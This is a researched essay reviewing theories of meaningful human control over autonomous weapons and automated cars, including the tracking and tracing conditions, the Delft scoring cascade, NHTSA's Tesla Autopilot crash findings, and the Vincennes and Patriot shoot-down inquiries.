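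Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the strategy in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from two premises that few people reject: a machine should not use force without any human control, and someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts her, without understanding why, does not really have control. They said the word "meaningful" mainly showed that policymakers still had to work out what kind of control was necessary.

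So a campaigner could support the phrase because she expected autonomous weapons to fail the test, while a government could support it because it expected its own weapons to pass. UNIDIR found that people already meant different things by it. Some wanted control over the weapon, some over its "critical functions", such as selecting and attacking targets, and some over each attack. Some thought an operator had to make every critical decision, while others thought reliable design could be enough. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive, warned that the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only appeared to settle the matter. The warning was fair, but a more precise phrase would probably have attracted fewer governments.

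### What the policy writers required

Roff and Moyes listed conditions that increase human control over any technology. It should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should know what they want to achieve, how the technology works and where it will operate. Someone should be able to act and intervene in time, and people should be accountable for the outcome.

Armies have to prepare for meaningful human control before a war and hold people to account after it, but Roff and Moyes insisted on control during each attack. They based this on Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take care to spare civilians. They inferred that a human must apply the law to each attack, so a general who approved the whole campaign cannot do this for the people below, and a weapon may not go from one attack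 to the next without a human order.

Roff and Moyes admitted that the law does not fix the size of an attack. An army might describe an autonomous weapon's strikes on similar objects across a wide area as a single attack, and one order would then satisfy the rule. They wanted states to require human control partly to stop the meaning of "attack" from stretching in this way.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armies already used. They proposed three components:

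- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers make the weapon controllable, and operators receive proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre were responding partly to a stricter proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sparrow co-founded. It would require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have attacked without complete information since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be called back either. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet few people would say that she lacks control.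 They also accepted that one person may choose a target and another may bomb it, with each responsible for his or her own part.

Horowitz and Scharre were right that a useful definition of meaningful human control should not rule out most weapons in history. But a standard based on existing practice will seldom show that practice to be inadequate. At least thirty countries had systems like the Phalanx, and Horowitz and Scharre counted these as under meaningful control because people set the rules, switch the system on and supervise it.

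They also described a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person acts before every shot but has no information about the target. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British MPs that control had to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. All these writers agreed that the button-presser lacks meaningful control, but explaining why required a theory, as did deciding whether people could have more meaningful control over a weapon without a button-presser.

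### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its theory from the debate on free will. Philosophers have long asked how people can be responsible for what they do if their actions have causes, such as their genes and upbringing. Compatibilists think they can be, provided they have the right kind of control. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this "guidance control". On their account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led her to act, which they call the mechanism, meets two conditions.

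The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act, or not to act, and to behave accordingly. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but his phobia prevents him from acting on that reason.

The mechanism must also be her own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. She believes, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are not her own. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

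Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main idea was to treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. When an officer uses an autonomous weapon, the mechanism includes the officer, her staff, the software and the sensors. The condition about reasons then becomes *tracking*, and the condition about ownership becomes *tracing*. They did not commit themselves to Fischer and Ravizza's view of free will, but thought it a promising basis for a theory of control even if it was wrong about responsibility in general.

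### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if it is demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many people, programs or devices stand between a human and the system's effects. To respond to those reasons, the system must also respond to the relevant facts.

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a person knows something only if her belief would follow the truth. Suppose a woman watches Federer reach match point in the Wimbledon final and switches off the television, sure that he will win. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's final, so her belief is true, but she didn't know it, because she would have believed the same if he had lost.

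For a weapon that must detect whether children are near a target, the test has two parts:

1. If there were no children, the system would not report any.
2. If there were children, the system would report them.

"Would" matters because the test covers situations that have not happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did so very well, but researchers found that it was detecting snow. Its good results did not show that it tracked wolves, because most of the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow and the program would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

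The condition requires the system to track human reasons as well as facts. If the people near the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander might have different reasons, and the system's behaviour should change to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, so people must decide how reliable a system needs to be for a given purpose.

### Tracing

Tracing is an older idea in the theory of responsibility. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to her choice to drink, much as Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy is responsible because she chose to drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person to all the people who build and use a machine. A system satisfies the tracing condition if at least one of the people involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it:

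- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards him or her because of those effects and the role he or she occupies.

On the Delft account, the same person must meet both requirements. Horowitz and Scharre accepted that several people could each be responsible for one part, but under the Delft view that is not enough if none of them understands how the whole system may behave.

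Formally putting a commander in charge is not enough for meaningful control either. Another scholar had argued that NATO's targeting procedures could already keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied with a list from Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to follow the law where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether the enemy could hack it. They doubted that commanders could judge all this just because official procedures told them to.

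### One weapon, changed one fact at a time

In a hypothetical case, an officer sends an uncrewed aircraft on a two-hour mission to destroy enemy radars along a stretch of coast. The aircraft finds radars by their signals, films the ground around each one, and doesn't fire if it detects civilians. The officer has studied the tests, knows that the aircraft can't see through trees, and chose this coast because it has none. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but she can call the aircraft back, and she accepts that she will have to answer for whatever it hits.

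This weapon seems to satisfy both conditions, although Roff and Moyes might object that each radar is a separate attack. The choice of coast matters as much as the software, because it keeps the aircraft away from situations it can't handle. Now change one fact each time and keep the rest:

- *The software doesn't recognise children.* Tracking fails, even if no child comes near a radar that day, because the aircraft would have fired if one had. Tracing fails too unless somebody knew about the defect or could have found it.
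- *The officer can't call the aircraft back.* After half an hour the two sides agree a ceasefire. Her reasons have changed but the aircraft keeps firing, so tracking fails. A gunner can't recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or so, which leaves little time for anything to change.
- *The officer has had no proper training.* She thinks the aircraft can see through trees. The programmers know that it can't, but assume that deciding where to use it is entirely her job. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the aircraft and expects to answer for it. It may still hit nothing but radars. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case and think it leaves a responsibility gap.
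- *The officer doesn't care about civilians.* She knows that the aircraft can't distinguish them from soldiers in a crowded port and sends it there anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a weapon used like this satisfies both conditions, because it does what the commander wants and she is plainly to blame. Meaningful human control does not prevent war crimes.

The aircraft that doesn't recognise children could be given an operator who must press a button before each strike. She sees a green light but no picture, and her orders are to press. This puts a human in the loop, but the aircraft would still fire at a radar with children beside it, so it still fails the tracking condition. The operator doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, since she doesn't know what the aircraft can do. If nobody else understands it, the system fails both conditions even though a human approves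 every strike. The original aircraft met both without human approval of individual strikes.

The operator would improve human control if she could see the ground and had the time and authority to refuse an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of 2018 could not respond properly to the laws of war on a changing battlefield, and that a robot which started attacks there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control. They left open the possibility that some weapons could respond properly in the right kind of operation.

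### Whose reasons the weapon should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven decline to say in general whose reasons count. They might be the commander's, the programmer's or the legislator's, and people have to decide case by case. This makes the account flexible, but people who disagree about whose reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a weapon is under control.

The case of the officer who attacks the port also shows that "reasons" is ambiguous. Her weapon responds to the reasons that moved her, but those were bad reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone actually acts, from normative reasons, which really count for or against an action. He argues that other writers have mostly meant something like motivating reasons, and that tracking should concern normative ones. He adds that this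 commits the theory to reasons that depend on who the agent is, such as a parent's special reason to save her own child. Someone who thinks everyone always has the same reasons, as many consequentialists do, could not accept the theory.

Veluwenkamp's reading gives engineers a better goal, because nobody should build a weapon to serve whatever its user wants. But on this reading the officer's weapon would presumably fail the tracking condition, so a carefully planned war crime would count as a loss of human control. It seems clearer to say that she had control and misused it, and to rely on the law to forbid what she did.

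Sometimes the reasons don't settle what to do, which *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises as a problem for both conditions. Article 36 noticed something similar in 2013. The law forbids attacks that cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage, but nobody can say exactly how much harm is excessive. A weapon can't track an answer that doesn't exist until someone makes a judgement. This is a good reason to leave such judgements to a person at the time, even where the machine recognises every relevant fact.

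### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think the debate has focused too much on blame. They deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, when a machine causes harm, either nobody did anything wrong and the harm is blameless, or somebody such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. They think the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If it isn't, there is a *control gap*.

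In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) redefined a control gap as the difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. They also proposed a duty to close such gaps, and listed meaningful human control as one of four ways to do so, along with safety engineering, social control and making artificial agents into moral agents. An army might therefore close the gap in the radar example with better sensors rather than a better-informed officer.

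Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the dismissal of responsibility gaps "deflationism", and argue that designing for meaningful human control can address all the kinds of gap they identify. Both sides are partly right. People living near the radars would care more about the risk of a mistaken strike than about who understood the software. But if a strike killed one of them, an acceptable error rate would not be the kind of explanation that Sparrow thinks the family is owed.

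### Too many meanings

Each word in "meaningful human control" can mean several things. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports Robbins's analysis of them. "Human" might refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the people the system affects. "Control" might apply to the training data, the conditions of use or the final output. "Meaningful" might describe the quality of the control, or rule out people without the right skills. Saying that a system is under meaningful human control therefore conveys very little unless the speaker specifies who controls what, and when.

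This criticism is less damaging to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who define the term, than to people who use it as a slogan. But their definition gives designers a large role. A critic could say that control at the design stage lets everyone escape responsibility, because the engineers finished their work years ago and the commander only switched the weapon on.

They reply that tracing should do more than identify a culprit afterwards. It requires someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm. Users must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make this check possible. Their definition is weaker, since it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the system's history, who need only be "in the position to understand" the system. A conscientious engineer who has since left the company might qualify, even if nobody on the battlefield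 understood the weapon. It would be safer to require such a person at the point of use as well.

### The wrong origin

Liu and Xu open their chapter by crediting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with introducing the concept of meaningful human control, but later trace the term to a 2013 paper by Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attributed the principle to Article 36 and presented their own work as a theory of it.

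Dating the idea to 2018 hides a change in it. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, and UNIDIR noticed within about a year that people were repeating the phrase without those words. The 2018 definition also leaves them out, which made it much easier to apply to cars and other machines that don't attack anyone. But a reader who starts from that definition could think that a well-designed weapon with no human deciding on each attack meets the original standard, which Article 36 proposed in order to rule such weapons out.

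## Meaningful human control of automated driving

From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft tried to turn tracking and tracing into tools for designing automated cars and judging existing ones. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring the results together in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. They assume people and institutions should stay in control of driving, even if nobody is holding the wheel.

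### Cars that share the driving

SAE International, an engineering body, divides driving automation into levels:

- *Levels 0 to 2.* A person drives. At level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system.
- *Level 3.* The car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when the system signals.
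- *Levels 4 and 5.* The car drives itself and needs nobody to take over, at level 4 only in certain conditions and at level 5 everywhere.

It is fairly easy to say who might be in control at the lowest and highest levels of driving automation. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) gives the driver as the candidate at level 0 and the system's designer at levels 4 and 5. At levels 1 to 3, either could be in control, and each may be relying on the other.

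Sharing the work also makes the driver worse at her part of it. Calvert and colleagues cite research showing that people who only monitor a car lose track of what is happening around them, react more slowly and often can't take over properly in an emergency. The Delft team also compared the skills drivers need at each level of automation with the skills they have, and found the most serious mismatch around level 3, where the car does all the driving but still depends on a person as backup.

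### A scale of reasons

Traffic psychologists already had an account of control, John Michon's 1985 distinction between strategic tasks, such as choosing a destination, tactical tasks, such as overtaking, and operational tasks, such as steering and braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that this account can set the standard for control too low. A person might count as controlling a car merely because it follows her general plan, and software could count as a controller although it can't be responsible for a crash.

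They turn instead to the philosophy of action, which has long noted that one action can have several true explanations. A car leaves the motorway because the driver wants to turn right, because she is going home, and because she wants an early night before work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. A proximal reason is simple and usually close in time to the car's movement, while a distal reason is more complex and works through many proximal ones. For example, from proximal to distal:

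- *Brake now.* This is the driver's immediate intention.
- *Overtake the lorry.* The driver intends this too, but it takes several movements of the wheel and pedals.
- *Get home safely.* This is the driver's plan for the whole journey.
- *Keep to the speed limit.* This reason belongs to the government, which expresses it through laws and road signs.
- *Protect people on the road.* This is a value that society holds, and it lies behind many traffic laws.

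Only the order matters. The scale still works for a vehicle on Mars that receives the command to avoid a crater fourteen minutes late.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time, but it failed to respond to his intention to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and the system could not detect that he was unable to step in. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

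The missing fallback is the more telling failure, because any sensor will sometimes miss something. Tesla built a system that depended on an attentive driver and gave it no way to cope without one.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons. This is surprising, because campaigners had used the phrase "meaningful human control" to limit automation, but it seems right for cars. Removing the fallback from the Tesla's successor would give the driver more to do and make them less likely to get home safely.

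### Lucy and John

A car that responds to several people's reasons needs a policy for conflicts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

Two invented drivers illustrate the rules. One, Lucy, distrusts automation and drives home by hand through thick fog. She can't see a wrecked car in her lane, so she means to go straight on. Her car cuts the engine and steers around the wreck, which overrides her immediate intention but serves her plan to get home safely.

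John reaches the same wreck with his car on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The pedals and steering wheel stop working, the car pulls over, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. The car does not respond to John's command or even to his plan to go home, but it does respond to society's rule about rescuing people.

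Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend John's car. They say that a different policy could give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. But the example shows a weakness in using the scale to settle conflicts. The scale orders reasons by distance, and the two rules rank them in that order, so a bad law gets the same priority as a good one. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that putting the theory into practice is morally problematic if the system tracks the wrong kind of reasons, and a car that always gave way to the more distal reason could do that.

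The rules also depend on the car's information being correct. If its sensors mistook steam from a drain for a burning wreck, John would be stuck at the roadside with a loose steering wheel.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a related objection, that no car is likely to understand reasons well enough to notice when they conflict. They reply that the "system" includes people and roads as well as the car, so the car doesn't have to recognise every reason itself. A speed bump, for instance, understands nothing, but it makes drivers respond to a council's wish to protect children. This reply works well for simple reasons that apply at a fixed place, but it wouldn't help with John's wreck, which could be anywhere.

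### Scoring the people in the chain

For tracing, the Delft team produced a scoring procedure, which it calls an evaluation cascade. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, offer it for cars that people no longer fully operate. The assessor lists everyone who might have control and rates them on a six-point scale, with 5 at the top, for four things:

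- whether they exert operational control over the car;
- how far a human is involved;
- how well they understand the system and can use it;
- how well they understand their own moral responsibility for it.

For each of the four, the assessor keeps only the highest score that anyone achieved. She then works down the list, and the running score can never rise above the one before it. The last running score is the result. If s(p, a) is the score of person p on aspect a, the result is

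S = min over a of [max over p of s(p, a)].

A chain of control is therefore only as strong as its weakest aspect. The team's example is a car that can switch between a human driver and an automated system. Its running scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2. Control of the pedals and wheel was not in doubt, but nobody scored well on understanding, so the car got 2 out of 5.

The scores in the following case are invented. A level 2 car approaches a fire engine stopped on a motorway. The driver accepts responsibility for a crash but thinks the car can detect stopped vehicles. An engineer at the manufacturer knows that it often can't, but he regards crashes as the driver's responsibility.

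| Illustrative scores | Operational control | Involvement | Understanding of the system | Grasp of own responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Engineer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Driving software | 5 | – | – | – |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The car gets a high score, 4 out of 5, but tracing fails, as it did for the officer with no proper training, because the engineer has the knowledge while the driver has the responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar case, in which a manufacturer knows the limits of its car but uses its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to a driver who overestimates the car, herself or both.

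The procedure misses the failure because it picks the best person separately for each aspect. It would be better to find each person's lowest score on the last three aspects first, and then take the best person:

S′ = max over p of [min over a of s(p, a)].

The driver then gets 2 and the engineer 1, so the result is 2. This version can never give a higher score than the original on the same aspects, and it is closer to the definition. In both versions, the scores are an assessor's judgements on a short scale. They are useful for finding where control is weakest, but a manufacturer shouldn't treat them as a measurement of safety.

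### Evidence from drivers and simulations

The Delft team also studied whether drivers could meet these conditions. In a focus group, eleven Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody takes responsibility for making sure buyers understand the assistance systems in their cars. They also didn't want monitoring an automated system to be a key part of driving or driver training, because it would take extensive training and a temperament that many people don't have. If they are right, a better manual won't be enough to meet the tracing condition at level 2.

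Other studies asked whether a car should adapt to its driver's personality. In an online questionnaire, 120 participants trusted automated driving about equally whatever their personality, apart from a moderate link between personality and trust among some women. The team had also planned a large driving simulator experiment on how people respond when the car asks them to take over, but the pandemic prevented it. Instead, researchers tested the method on themselves in two studies with one participant each. These could show that heart rate is a usable measure of workload, but not how drivers in general behave.

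In a simulation, an automated car learned to overtake a cyclist on a city street while balancing safety against arriving on time. The simulation showed that engineers can build some human reasons into a car's calculations, but it left out the influence of society's values on acceptable risk because nobody knew how to express it as an equation. Santoni de Sio and colleagues admit that most of their work was desk research and simulation, with little feedback from real roads. None of the studies they describe tested whether cars that score better on the cascade crash less often.

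*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) examines Tesla users' perceptions in terms of meaningful human control. Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), examines how an automated car should make decisions that respond to reasons.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, extends the approach to any autonomous system. He places the machine, its user and any remote supervisor at the centre, designers, trainers and the physical environment around them, and regulators and society on the outside. Control can improve close to the machine, as users gain experience, or from a distance, when engineers send out new software. He also wants a backup in case the main controller fails, which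 he says the theory lacked. The framework is a good checklist of whom to ask. It helps much less with tracking, which requires a machine to respond to reasons, because Calvert leaves the technical design for this outside his scope. He reports that research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way and that the results seem to depend heavily on the field.

### Sixteen crashes with emergency vehicles

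Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit fire engines, police cars and road-maintenance lorries that had stopped on motorways. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an investigation in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen such crashes from January 2018 to January 2022. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

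That figure is an average, so it may not hold for every crash, although Futurism reported it as if it did. NHTSA didn't say why Autopilot disengaged and didn't accuse Tesla of arranging it. The software might have lost its path, or the driver might have braked at the last moment. At 110 kilometres an hour a car travels about thirty metres in a second, so a driver who took over then could do almost nothing.

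The earlier seconds matter more. In the crashes with video, the driver would have been able to see the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 240 metres at that speed. In all eleven crashes for which investigators had detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, and no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four of these drivers had received no attention alert since they last switched Autopilot on.

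Tracking failed first, because the cars followed the drivers' choice to use Autopilot but did not respond to their wish to arrive safely or to society's wish to protect firefighters at work. The same thing happened on many roads over four years, so it was probably not just bad luck with individual sensors. The handover was mostly a failure of tracing, because it returned control to a driver who had no time to use it and who, judging by the eight seconds, had not understood how closely she needed to watch.

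NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found the same pattern in a larger review. Investigators examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. In 109 cases, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds. The drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's test for paying attention.

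NHTSA blamed much of this on the design. Autopilot could do a lot but did little to check that drivers were paying attention, and its name suggested that the driver was not in control. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas competitors' systems paused and then resumed. In 55 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed in more detail, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the car kept controlling its speed, so for a few seconds nobody was steering, though the driver probably thought the car was. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to address the weak checks on drivers.

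These figures show that having hands on the wheel is poor evidence of control. Because they cover only crashes, they don't show how often drivers noticed a hazard in time or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

### Why the law can reward a late handover

If whoever controls a car is responsible for its crash, the manufacturer benefits when a person is in control at impact. At level 2 the driver must supervise throughout, so a handover shouldn't change who is legally in charge. But a company can still use a log showing that the system was off at impact to help deny that the system was to blame. Futurism thought that NHTSA's finding cast doubt on crash reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had circulated in Autopilot's defence. Crash statistics can guard against this by including crashes that happen shortly after the system disengages. Tesla has said that it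 counts crashes within five seconds of disengagement, and NHTSA's reporting rules use thirty seconds.

The rule that the driver is always responsible gives carmakers less reason to pay for a better camera to watch the driver's eyes, or for software that stops the car safely when the driver doesn't respond. The Miami verdict that put a third of the fault on Tesla gives them more reason to do so.

The incentive is stronger at level 3, because German and British law both relieve the person of some duties while the system is driving. The timing of a request to take over can then decide who is responsible. Early and frequent requests protect the manufacturer, while a late one leaves the driver with a duty she can't fulfil. Lawmakers could remove much of the incentive by basing responsibility on who was in control when the crash could still have been avoided. For the sixteen Teslas, that would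 usually have been several seconds before impact, when Autopilot was on and the driver should have been watching. The manufacturer and the driver would then share responsibility, which seems right.

### Choosing the reasons again

The move from weapons to cars produced a more useful idea of control. In the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, control means one driver's ability to steer the vehicle directly, and by that definition a driverless taxi is out of control. On the Delft view, it could still be under meaningful human control, because someone at the company could satisfy the tracing condition instead of a driver. Calvert points out that a leading framework for weapons focuses on the operator and leaves out almost everyone else, whereas the Delft work on driving also includes engineers, regulators and road designers.

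But the theory relied partly on unstated assumptions about war. In war, the enemy, the commander and the laws of war largely determine which reasons a weapon should respond to.

Unlike an autonomous weapon, an automated car has no enemy, and everyone near it has a claim to safety, including people who never chose to share the road with it. Their interests often conflict in small ways. For example, a slower car is safer for a child on the pavement but annoys the driver behind. Traffic law settles some of these conflicts, but drivers often follow informal customs instead, such as going slightly over the limit to keep up with the traffic. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count both laws and informal norms as reasons a car might respond to, but their scale can't determine which should take priority.

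A car also has no commander. In the coastal radar example, the officer controlled her aircraft largely by sending it somewhere it could work properly. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term "boxed autonomy" for a human confining a weapon to certain operations, and a car's equivalent is the set of roads and conditions for which its maker designed the system. Tesla described Autopilot's limits in the owner's manual, but drivers could ignore them. When NHTSA analysed 106 Autopilot crashes in 2022, about a quarter seemed to result mainly from using the system where the manual warned that it might not work properly, such as on ordinary roads or in rain or snow. A soldier who did the same would be disobeying an order, but a driver is only ignoring the manual. So the maker has to build the limits into the car, and a regulator has to check that it has done so.

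## Military automation accidents and their causes

Armed forces had people supervising largely automatic machines decades before carmakers did, and the official inquiries into the resulting accidents are often very detailed. Some of these accidents support the point writers on AI tend to use them to make, that people trust computers too much, but in the most famous one the crew ignored correct information from the computer.

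### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what the system measured and many of the buttons the crew pressed.

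The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the captain of *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, turned the firing key while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

The crew got two things wrong about the aircraft:

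- *Its identity.* Aircraft carry a transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout, but one operator saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had to move the area his equipment was querying by hand, and for about 90 seconds he left it near the airport while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered.
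- *Its altitude.* Aegis showed the airliner climbing steadily, and it had reached 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. But a petty officer kept calling out that it was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting.

Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes. He had meant to fire at 20 miles but held off. When an officer said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The aircraft didn't answer repeated radio warnings, probably because the pilot was too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. At about ten miles, Rogers thought he could wait no longer.

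The evidence that Aegis showed the airliner climbing is strong. Its radar data matched the altitude that the airliner's transponder was sending, and the crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, also saw the plane climbing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Rogers relied on his air-warfare adviser, who put too much trust in colleagues' mistaken reports of what the system showed. The adviser could have checked the altitude on a small screen in front of him, but he told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

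Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment," meaning that he was sure an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have called out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and that others mistook it for altitude.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation for the report that the airliner was descending. *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while *Sides* tracked it as 4131. The computer matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131, and 4474 was reassigned to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, a crew member answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

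Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and so ruled out that kind of mix-up. But someone could still have asked about the old number, 4474, and received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. This explanation is incomplete at best, because the system seems to have dropped 4474 before the last reports of a descent.

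Aegis was accurate but not easy to use. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude. The inexperienced officer coordinating the air defence repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and another operator pressed one button more than twenty times because the coordinator had not completed an earlier step. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended redesigning the displays.

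Two people outside *Vincennes* seem to have trusted Aegis too much. The captain of *Sides* judged that the aircraft was civilian but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis gave *Vincennes* better information. Confidence in Aegis also influenced the regional commander who agreed to the attack.

Crowe may have contributed to the belief that the machine was wrong. He first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably hadn't settled the decision, but General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a descent might have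 been pivotal.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped review what went wrong in Iraq.

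On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its course and speed matched the Patriot air defence system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

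The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- The Patriot criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. British investigators thought that criteria based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have would have been much narrower.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
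- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second kind of transponder query.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is believable given the information the crew had.

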